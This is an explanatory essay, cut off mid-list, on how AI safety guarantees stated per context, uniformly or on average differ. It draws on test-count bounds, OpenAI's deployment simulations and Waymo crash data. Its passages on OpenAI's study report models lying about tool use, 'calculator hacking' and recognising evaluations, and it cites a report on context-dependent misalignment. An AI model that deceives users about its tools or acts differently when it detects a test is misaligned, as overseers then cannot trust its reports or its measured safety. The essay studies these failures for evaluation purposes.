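# Why safety guarantees that hold in each context can fail across a whole deployment

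## Safety claims about each context, all contexts and the average

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim that the system will rarely or never do some specified harm, together with the evidence for that claim. Developers offer these guarantees when they release a model, and customers and regulators act on them. But people use the same system in many contexts. They write to one chatbot in dozens of languages, about homework and about medicines, and some try to get something dangerous out of it. A guarantee can cover each context separately, all contexts at once, or the average over the contexts that users happen to bring. These three claims differ in strength and need different evidence, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

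Readers of evaluation reports often have to work out which claim they are reading. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain how they get from the results of their published dangerous-capability tests to the conclusion that their models are safe. To supply that step, readers need knowledge of biology or computer security, depending on the harm, and some logic that is the same for every harm.

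### Contexts, failure rates and the deployment mix

A context, written c, is a condition under which people use the system, such as a type of request, a language, a road type for a self-driving car or, at the finest grain, a single input. Whoever makes the safety claim decides how finely to divide the contexts and which ones to include. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers assure a system under particular environmental conditions, called its operational design domain, and leave aside contrived scenarios it wasn't designed for. "Every context" then means every context inside that domain, so the guarantee is easier to make when the domain is narrow.

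The failure rate in a context, r(c), is the probability that the system causes the specified harm when someone uses it in context c. Tests can only estimate r(c). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that even if the model stays the same, a measured harm rate changes with how testers try to provoke the harm, how they score answers, what threat they have in mind and how they sample. Two values of r(c) are comparable only if all four of these are held fixed.

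The deployment mix is the share of real use that falls in each context. If w(c) is the share of context c and r(c) is its failure rate, the average failure rate is the sum of w(c) × r(c) over all contexts. In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's assistant answers customers' questions about medicines, and a failure means that somebody takes a dangerous dose. If 95% of the questions come in English, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 5% come in other languages, with a failure rate of 4%, the average is 0.095% + 0.2% = 0.295%. The chain could truthfully advertise a failure rate under 0.3%, even though a customer who writes in Polish faces a rate of 4%, more than thirteen times the average.

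One more ingredient is the safeguard, written s, which is whatever the developer adds to keep the failure rate down: a filter on answers, a set of instructions, a rule about when to refuse. Since r(c) depends on it, r(s, c) stands for the failure rate in context c with safeguard s in place. The three kinds of claim then look like this, with ε for the bound on the failure rate:

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
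|---|---|---|
| Per-condition | Each context has a guarantee, but the bound, the safeguard or the evidence may differ between contexts | For every c there are s and ε with r(s, c) ≤ ε |
| Uniform | One bound, one safeguard and one body of evidence hold for all contexts together | There are s and ε such that, for every c, r(s, c) ≤ ε |
| On-average | The failure rate, averaged over a stated deployment mix, stays within a bound | For stated s, ε and w, the sum of w(c) × r(s, c) is at most ε |

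The symbols leave out the evidence, which matters as much as the bound. They also allow ε to be 100%, a bound that every failure rate satisfies. A per-condition claim is therefore informative only if it gives the bound for each context, or at least a maximum that no bound exceeds.

The ordinary wording of a safety claim seldom shows which row applies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its sample top-level claim is "AI System X is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments." This usefully limits the domain, but it could mean that every approved firm gets the same low failure rate, that each firm gets a configuration that suits it, or that failures are rare across all firms' documents combined. The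 paper treats such a claim as a placeholder for more specific claims, which must state which meaning is intended.

### The order of the quantifiers

The per-condition and uniform claims in the table use almost the same words in a different order. Logicians call "for every" and "there is" quantifiers, and quantifier order means which comes first. "For every lock there is a key that opens it" describes any ordinary building, where the key can depend on the lock. "There is a key that opens every lock" describes a building with a master key.

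The standard mathematical illustration uses the powers of a number x between 0 and 1. As n grows, xⁿ gets as close to zero as anyone likes, so for every such x there is an n that makes xⁿ less than 0.01. The n required depends heavily on x.

| x | Smallest n with xⁿ below 0.01 | 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 44 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 459 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 0.1% |

No single n brings xⁿ down to 0.01 for every x below 1. If n = 4,603, for example, x = 0.9999 gives an xⁿ of about 0.63. Every other n fails too, because the nth root of 0.01 is below 1, and any x between that root and 1 gives an xⁿ above 0.01. Mathematicians say that xⁿ converges to zero pointwise, but not uniformly, on the numbers below 1.

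The last column of the table also applies to testing. If a system fails each test with probability 1 − x, and the tests are independent, then xⁿ is the probability that it passes n tests in a row and the failure goes undetected. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability and finds that the same 4,603 prompts are needed to keep it below 1% when the true failure rate is 0.1%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts and would miss such a failure about 12% of the time. A long enough test is almost certain to expose any given failure rate above zero, but testers have to choose n before they know the rate, and no single n is large enough for every rate.

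Augustin-Louis Cauchy is usually said to have confused the two orders in his 1821 textbook *Cours d'Analyse*. He stated that if the terms of a convergent series are continuous functions (functions without jumps), then their sum is continuous too. On a modern reading this is false. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are continuous for x from 0 to 1, but their limit is 0 everywhere below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1. The series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + … has this limit as its sum, because its first n terms add up to xⁿ. The theorem becomes true under uniform convergence, when one n works for all x. *Cauchy's Infinitesimals, His Sum Theorem, and Foundational Paradigms* (Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues, 2017) discusses the historian Judith Grabiner's version of the usual account, in which Cauchy's verbal style gave him no means of distinguishing convergence at each x from uniform convergence.

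Historians dispute this. Bascelli and colleagues argue that it forces later language on Cauchy, who reasoned with infinitely small quantities and never alternated quantifiers. When he returned to the theorem in 1853, he required the remainder of the series to become infinitely small "always", which they take to include values of x infinitely close to the point where the sum jumps. He checked this condition on the series sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, whose sum has jumps, and found that at x = 1/n the remainder after n terms stays near 0.62 for very large n. Scholars still disagree on whether he was correcting the theorem of 1821 or clarifying it. The Universe of Discourse's *Cauchy and the continuum* (2014) defends him differently, arguing that he wrote about series, not sequences, and could hardly have overlooked an example as easy as xⁿ. Cauchy did state the theorem for series, but this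 defence is weaker than it seems, because xⁿ can be rewritten as a series in one line.

### Where the gap opens

The claim "r(c) ≤ ε in every context", with the same ε throughout, is already uniform in the bound. If the pharmacy chain's assistant fails at most 0.1% of the time in every language, then it fails at most 0.1% of the time in the worst language. A per-condition claim can be weaker than a uniform one if the bound or the safeguard varies with the context, if the confidence is separate for each context, or if "every context" means only the contexts that somebody tested.

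Uneven testing usually produces a bound that varies by context. Suppose the chain runs 2,100 tests in English, 520 in Spanish and 30 in Welsh, and finds no failures. For n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the ε that solves (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, which is the power sequence again. Kaur gives bounds of 0.14% for 2,100 tests and 0.57% for 520, and the same formula gives 9.5% for 30. Only the 9.5% bound holds for all three languages. A fourth language with a single test and no failure would raise this common bound to 95%. If there are enough rare languages, each can have its own bound while the common bound is almost uninformative.

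Developers deliberately vary safeguards by context. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it; organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement is sensible, and it supports the per-condition claim that each group of users has a version that suits it. But a guarantee for the general public depends on Fable's safeguards, so it would not cover someone who gained unauthorised access to a Mythos account. Guarantees can also depend on the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before each conversation. Anthropic reports that on its own site, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the way Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.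 A firm that builds on the model without those instructions cannot assume the same improvement.

Separate confidence is harder to spot because the bound and the safeguard can both be the same everywhere. Kaur proposes a reporting template that evaluators would complete once for each harm category, with a 95% bound in each. If there are twenty categories with 520 clean tests each, the bound is 0.57% in every category, which looks like a uniform claim. But each bound comes from a method that is right at least 95% of the time, and the chance that all twenty bounds are right together, their simultaneous confidence, can be lower.

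Finally, a claim about "every context" may cover only the contexts on the testers' list. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* imagines a charity whose AI agent can read donor records and send emails, and has instructions never to disclose donors' details. The agent leaks nothing in ten thousand tests. People might then claim that no leak occurred in those tests, that the agent passed the evaluation, that it will not leak in use, or that it cannot leak. Only the first two claims are about the contexts tested, but people move from them to the last without noticing. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares this to an error that biologists learn to avoid. A drug that slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells may do nothing to another line, even one from the same kind of cancer, so a flawless experiment on the first two can still leave a wider conclusion unsupported.

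A proof can cover every case in an unlimited domain, which no list of tests can do. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) treats the safety of a program as a statement about every input and every number of steps (logicians call statements of this "for every" form Π₁). A finite proof by induction on the number of steps covers all runs by showing that the program starts safe and that no step takes it from a safe state to an unsafe one. The proof still depends on a sound proof checker and on definitions that capture the harm people care about. No such proof is available for an unsafe program, and no general procedure sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

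### Two safeguards and two contexts

The varying safeguard is the case where a per-condition claim can be perfect while the uniform claim is poor. Suppose pharmacists and the public both ask the medicines assistant for the maximum dose of a strong painkiller. The assistant could answer in full with a warning, or withhold the figure and advise the person to consult a professional. Pharmacists need the figure to catch errors in prescriptions, so withholding it lets some dangerous doses through, but some members of the public would misuse or misread it. The failure rates used to illustrate this are invented.

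| Safeguard | Pharmacists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 0% | 10% |
| Withhold the figure | 10% | 0% |

A summary could truthfully say that for every context there is a safeguard with a failure rate of zero. But no safeguard in the table has a failure rate of zero in every context, and whichever of the two the chain installs, the best bound that holds for both groups is 10%. The bound therefore rises from zero to 10% when "there is a safeguard" comes before "for every context" instead of after it.

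The average failure rate falls between the two groups' rates and depends on how many questions each group sends. If pharmacists send 90% of the questions, full answers fail 1% of the time on average and withholding fails 9% of the time. With equal numbers of questions from each group, both safeguards average 5%. The chain can use the average to see which safeguard does less harm under a given mix, but this doesn't make either safeguard safe for both groups. The chain could improve its uniform bound by tossing a coin to choose the safeguard for each question. Each group would then get the wrong safeguard half the time, and the failure rate would be 5% in both contexts.

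If a system could tell who is asking, it could apply the right safeguard to each person and so combine the two safeguards into one that never fails. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that this depends on what the system can observe, for guards, which are rules that accept or reject a case based on an observation. A guard makes the same decision on any two cases that produce the same observation, so a guard that never errs can exist only if no acceptable case produces the same observation as an unacceptable one. A pharmacist and a patient can type the same question word for word. If the system relies on what people say about themselves, and 20% of the public call themselves pharmacists, the failure rate for the public is 20% of 10%, or 2%, on the generous assumption that those people are no more likely than the rest to come to harm.

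Researchers have begun to test language models for this pattern. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) turns items from existing safety benchmarks into pairs. The first version of each item presents the situation under nominal conditions, and the second adds an update that changes which choice is safe, for example by revealing a hidden drawback of the option that looked right. The paper reports accuracy on the first version as static accuracy and on the second as situational robustness, and it calls a model brittle if its static accuracy is high but its situational robustness is much lower. Testing such a model only on nominal cases would hide this weakness, much as the chain's test of its safeguard covered only pharmacists.

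### Which claims imply which

A uniform claim is the strongest of the three. If one safeguard keeps r(c) at or below ε in all contexts, the same bound holds for each context taken alone and for the average over any deployment mix. Replacing each r(c) with ε cannot lower the average, and the result is exactly ε because the shares sum to 1. Conversely, if the average is at most ε for every possible mix, it is at most ε for the mix that puts all use into the worst context, so r(c) is at most ε in every context.

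A per-condition claim that lists a bound for each context implies a bound on the average, which is the average of the listed bounds, as long as the system runs the right safeguard in each context. Suppose that 80% of the assistant's questions come in English, 18% in Spanish and 2% in Welsh. The bounds of 0.14%, 0.57% and 9.5% then combine to about 0.4%, provided that all three are correct. The weak bound for Welsh raises the average only a little because few people write in Welsh, but the evidence still supports no bound lower than 9.5% for those who do.

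A claim about one average implies neither of the others, though it loosely limits the failure rate in common contexts. Since w(c) × r(c) is one of the terms in the average, it cannot exceed ε, the bound on the average, so r(c) is at most ε divided by w(c). In the earlier example, with an average under 0.3%, a group of languages with 5% of the use has a failure rate of at most 6% (the true figure was 4%). For any context with less than 0.3% of the use, this limit is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the failure rate.

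The average under one mix also does not limit the average under another. If the pharmacy chain expands abroad until half its questions come in languages other than English, its average failure rate rises from 0.295% to 2.05% without any change to the assistant. In Kaur's extreme case, all the failures occur on inputs that are very rare in testing but make up almost all of real use, so the failure rate can be close to one even when the tests find no failures. A safety claim based on tests therefore has to assume some link between the two mixes, and Kaur has evidence that leaving this assumption unstated is unsafe. The prompts in two popular collections of harmful requests resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble 9,089 real user queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the collections differ from real attackers' requests.

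An average over a test set depends on the mix of cases in it, even if nobody chose that mix deliberately. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) observes that a single score for refusing too much and refusing too little depends on the proportion of unsafe requests, so a permissive model is favoured when most requests in the test are safe and a cautious one when most are unsafe. It also cites an experiment in which irrelevant added text improved some answers and worsened others. The changes largely cancelled out in the mean, but the worst-affected items became substantially worse. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give in industrial settings, recommends a set of scores over a single figure because two systems can tie on the total when one handles degraded evidence badly and the other merely tends to pick a less useful action that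 is still permissible. An operator whose sensors often fail would want to know which system handles degraded evidence badly.

Some developers distinguish between these forms of claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the possibility that the company's models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It claims that pervasive, undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present, but claims only that the expected harm is low for severe misalignment that depends on the context. Expected harm is an average of possible harms weighted by their probability, so it can be low even if a model behaves very badly in some context, provided that context is rare enough or the damage there is small enough. The report separately claims that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is likely to be mitigated, which concerns what happens if a model does encounter such a context.

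## The case for claims about the average

The best reason for making claims about averages is that they let us calculate expected harm, the quantity in Anthropic's claim about context-dependent misalignment. At an average failure rate of 0.295%, the pharmacy chain would expect 2,950 dangerous doses from a million questions, whichever contexts the failures fall in. A regulator who has to approve one of two assistants, and wants as few people as possible to take a dangerous dose, should choose the one with the lower average, even if its worst context is worse. If some failures do more damage than others, the regulator can multiply each failure rate by the damage and compare those averages instead.

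Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, already presents its record as an amount of harm avoided. The company says its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*).

An average is also easier to measure than the failure rate in each context. If the chain picks questions at random from those its customers ask, each context appears in the sample about as often as it does in use, so the share of failures in the sample is a direct estimate of the average. The chain doesn't have to list the contexts or work out how common each one is. A random sample of 10,000 questions gives much the same precision whether customers write in two languages or two hundred, whereas separate estimates for two hundred languages would need far more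 tests. Once the assistant is in use, the chain can draw a new sample to check its claim.

### From a sample to a bound

The failure rate in a sample will rarely equal the true average, so a claim about the average needs a margin of error. In 1934 the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson worked out a way to calculate one. Suppose k failures occur in n independent trials. The upper end of their 95% interval is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability. If 30 of 10,000 sampled questions end in failure, the interval runs from about 0.20% to 0.43%. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of samples produce an interval that contains it.

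A safety claim usually needs only the upper end, so the whole 5% can go on that side. The bound is then the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. With no failures, this is the ε that solves (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, the formula that gave the bounds for English, Spanish and Welsh. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and ten raise it to about 17/n.

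In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, used this kind of calculation to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used the human record for 2013, when 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) reports this as the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as reliable as human drivers. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed twelve and a half years to cover the full distance.

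The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would drive 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time, and a fleet twice as safe would do so about 22% of the time. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo has now driven almost as far as the 2016 calculation required, but distance alone isn't enough. Besides the requirement about deaths, the rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same mix of conditions. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that each software update, and each change in the environment where the cars drive, may invalidate earlier experience. He adds that the human death rate varies so much with circumstances that it is hard to say what the benchmark should be.

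### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Before a release, researchers have no real conversations with the new model to sample, so in 2026 OpenAI used conversations with the previous model instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of failure, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search. The share of replies with each kind of failure is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade its real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

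The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. Each forecast is an average over all the contexts in the sample, which makes it an on-average claim that reality can contradict. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

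| Kind of failure | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as though it had looked something up. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4, and was also wrong about the direction of change.

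The forecasts did better on direction in general. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only nine kinds of prohibited content. Over three releases, the real rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The forecasts got the direction right in 12 of those cases, and the usual test in seven. When smaller changes were included, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

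OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically give a forecast of about 7 or 15. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low for 12 of the 20 kinds of failure and too high for seven, so treating the forecasts as upper bounds would have been wrong more often than right. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate stayed the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but had no advantage where the rate changed little.

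Two details of the study affect how much we should trust these comparisons. The researchers improved the simulation and revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out, but before they looked at the outcomes. They also traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT environment. They calculate that if the two environments had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

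The mix of conversations matters too. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. That is still accurate enough to be useful to outside auditors, who can't see the private data. Even the recent data cover only part of ChatGPT's use, because the study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. For the typical kind of failure, rates also varied more during the weeks one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

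#### Rare failures

A sample provides little information about failures too rare to appear in it. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of failure that nobody had listed in advance. They assumed their automated audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times in a sample that size, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

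The audit found nothing new, which supports a limit of about 0.003% on any unlisted kind of failure. The weak point is the assumption about the audit, which is backed by a single retrospective success. In that case, the audit picked out calculator hacking from simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model in which that behavior first appeared.

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure how often a failure happens if the rate is below 1 in 200,000 messages. The paper's example of a failure the method would miss is a catastrophic one that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. For this reason, both the company and the researchers recommend using the simulation in addition to tests that deliberately provoke rare failures.

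#### Whether the model recognises a test

An average measured in tests is of little use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations, 5.12% of the simulated ones, and 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests, including well-known sets of coding and mathematics problems. The model's private reasoning showed a similar pattern. It referred to how others might be overseeing or grading the model in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 76% of one group of conventional tests for cheating on tasks.

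Work with tools is harder to simulate, because the new model may issue a command that does not appear in the original conversation. OpenAI used a second model to simulate the computer's responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A third model, asked to tell the real continuation from the simulated one, was wrong 11.6% of the time at first. When the second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date and records of similar commands, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

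### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Researchers can measure the average safety of automated driving in real use and compare it with that of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years from 2021 to 2024.

Crash counts for Waymo and human drivers were hard to compare because federal rules made Waymo report even a scrape, while human drivers often don't tell the police about crashes that cause real damage. The three researchers read the description of every Waymo incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, counting doubtful cases against Waymo. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported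 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The human figures leave out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet go and where crash rates can differ from those on city streets.

The human data cover the same areas and years as Waymo's, but in different proportions. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city and year by Waymo's mileage hardly changes the result. With that weighting, human drivers would have had about 206 crashes where Waymo had 64, which makes Waymo's rate 69% lower.

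The average can be estimated much more precisely than the rates for separate conditions. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so the true rate there could be several times lower or higher than the human rate. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent for Waymo, but that figure is based on only three crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 62% fewer to 269% more.

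Fatal crashes are even rarer, and Waymo had none in these 50 million miles. By the rule of three, that gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The human drivers in the study were in about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's record up to 2024 is therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate well below the human rate or more than twice as high.

Injuries lie between these extremes. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but about half of its cars that crashed had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven cars and found that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Whether to correct for this depends on the claim. Fewer people are hurt when cars are empty, so the uncorrected figure is right for total harm per mile, but a passenger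 deciding whether to take a Waymo needs the figure for occupied cars.

Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the Waymo vehicles they studied and warn that it may not hold in new cities or for other companies. They also say that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a system safe, because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

### Scores that average over a test set

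The OpenAI and Waymo figures are averages over real use or a close imitation of it, whereas most published safety scores are averages over prompts that researchers wrote or selected. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) use the proportion of passes and failures as their main or only measure. The benchmarks typically report this proportion without a confidence interval, although a Clopper-Pearson interval can be computed in one line of code.

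An interval would account only for sampling error. To estimate expected harm from a benchmark score, a reader also needs to know how often people make such requests and how much damage a failure does. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for where the lines are drawn. Yu and colleagues recommend calling the score an observed frequency instead of a probability, and combining it with data on how common the requests are in real use. When they did this, systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk. Without this step, a score may still be useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but it isn't a claim about average harm in a deployment.

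### How much an average permits

Even when the average failure rate over real use is correct, some contexts can have high failure rates. Markov's inequality gives the largest share of use that such contexts can make up. Let a be the average failure rate, and let S be the share of use in contexts whose failure rate is at least k times a. These contexts contribute at least S × k × a to the average. Failure rates can't be negative, so the other contexts can't cancel any of this contribution, and it can't exceed a. Therefore, S is at most 1/k.

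A limit on the average failure rate also limits how much use can take place in contexts where the system often fails, and this holds without any list of contexts. If the average failure rate is 1 in 100,000, at most 0.1% of use can take place in contexts where the system fails 1% of the time or more. But the share can be as high as 0.1%. A context with that share of use and a failure rate of 1% contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is the whole average if the system never fails elsewhere. The same arithmetic applies to marginal coverage, which means that a method's prediction sets contain the truth in a stated share of cases on average. The method's errors can still be concentrated in a few kinds of input.

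A defender of averages can correctly reply that ten failures in a million uses add up to the same total harm, whoever suffers them. This is less persuasive to the people in the bad context. If failures are independent, someone who asks 100 questions there has a 63% chance of meeting at least one, compared with about 0.1% for someone whose 100 questions are spread over the whole deployment.

Sampling real use doesn't necessarily reveal the problem either. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, about 700 would belong to the bad context and about seven would end in failure. If this were a new kind of failure, it would probably occur fewer than the ten times that Williams and colleagues assume their audit needs. If it were a known kind, the graders would find the seven failures and correctly report an average of 1 in 100,000. But if someone separated out those 700 conversations, the 95% interval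 for their failure rate would run from about 0.4% to 2.1%, and even the lower end is about 400 times the average.

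## The case for claims about each context separately

Each customer uses a system in a particular context, and the failure rate there can be much higher than the average. The pharmacy chain's Polish customers face a failure rate of 4%, compared with 0.295% overall. If the chain eliminated every failure in English, the rate in other languages could rise from 4% to 5.9% without pushing the average above 0.295%. The chain may be tempted to start with English because it has the most customers and tests there.

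The same mistake can also do more damage in one context than in another. Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed on this, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025). One of their examples is a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. An average weighted by damage would reflect that difference, but it still wouldn't give the person at home the chance of a spill there. According to the report, a medical model also has to check whether its predictions apply to each new patient, who may differ from the people in the training data.

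Separate claims are also easier to act on. If the chain knows that its assistant fails 4% of the time in Polish, it can send Polish questions to a pharmacist and leave the English service running. An average of 0.295% doesn't show that the failure rates differ between the two languages.

### Operational design domains

Engineers who build automated vehicles already limit their claims to an operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Because a domain can belong to a single feature of a driving system, one car can have several. In EU law, the European Commission describes automated valet parking as a parking feature that works within an operational design domain. The manufacturer could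 define a different domain for a motorway feature in the same car and support its claims about that feature with different evidence.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about railways, uses an example from welding. A model checks photographs of welds for defects, and experts have set limits on the brightness of each photograph, its rotation (30° either way) and how far the piece may shift in the frame (5 millimetres). Software can verify limits like these while the system is running. If a photograph is rotated by 40°, the factory can pass it to a human inspector.

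Regulators have adopted the idea too. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum approved the first international regulation for fully driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the January draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geography, roads, weather, lighting and traffic, but set no numerical performance requirements. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. A car could meet that standard on average over its domain but drive worse than a competent human at night, so the manufacturer still has to say whether its claim holds in each of the domain's conditions.

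General-purpose AI systems usually lack even a defined domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that most algorithm audits test a system's general properties without considering where people will use it. The paper proposes domains for these systems that would specify details including the application and the role of the humans who work with them. For the pharmacy assistant, the domain might be questions from adults about over-the-counter medicines, in English or Spanish, with a pharmacist available to take over.

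### Safety cases for a given context

Safety cases also tie a claim to a context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition from safety engineering that limits the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases for the most capable AI systems, with the same kind of limit.

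A safety argument can depend heavily on the deployment context. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that learns honesty by playing a debating game. Three of its four main claims concern the agent: it is good at the game, being good at the game implies that it is mostly honest, and it won't become much less honest in use. The fourth is that the deployment context tolerates some errors. The same agent might therefore be safe enough to suggest experiments that scientists will check, but not to run a chemical plant where one wrong answer could kill someone.

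Showing that each part of a system is safe doesn't automatically show that the whole system is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) asks developers to show first that each subsystem, such as an AI agent with a classifier that monitors it, is unlikely to cause a disaster on its own, and then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. A developer who argues context by context needs a similar second step wherever events in one context can affect another.

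Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on tests at the time of release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test results are only part of the argument for its safety. A good design decision may also protect people in contexts that nobody has tested, whereas a clean test record from other contexts is weak evidence of safety there. A safety case can also go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that many applications run on a model owned by another company, which may update it without notice, so that the safety case describes a system no longer in use.

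### A harm bound for the question at hand

Operational design domains and safety cases fix the contexts in advance. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes calculating a bound for each context as it arises. Nobody can test a system on every possible question and answer, but it may be feasible to assess the one answer the system is about to give.

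Their method needs a collection of theories about the world. Each theory assigns a probability to any data the system might observe, and a probability of harm to any action in any context. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Give each theory a prior weight. As data arrive, multiply each weight by the probability that the theory assigned to those data, and rescale so that the weights sum to 1. The results are the posterior weights.
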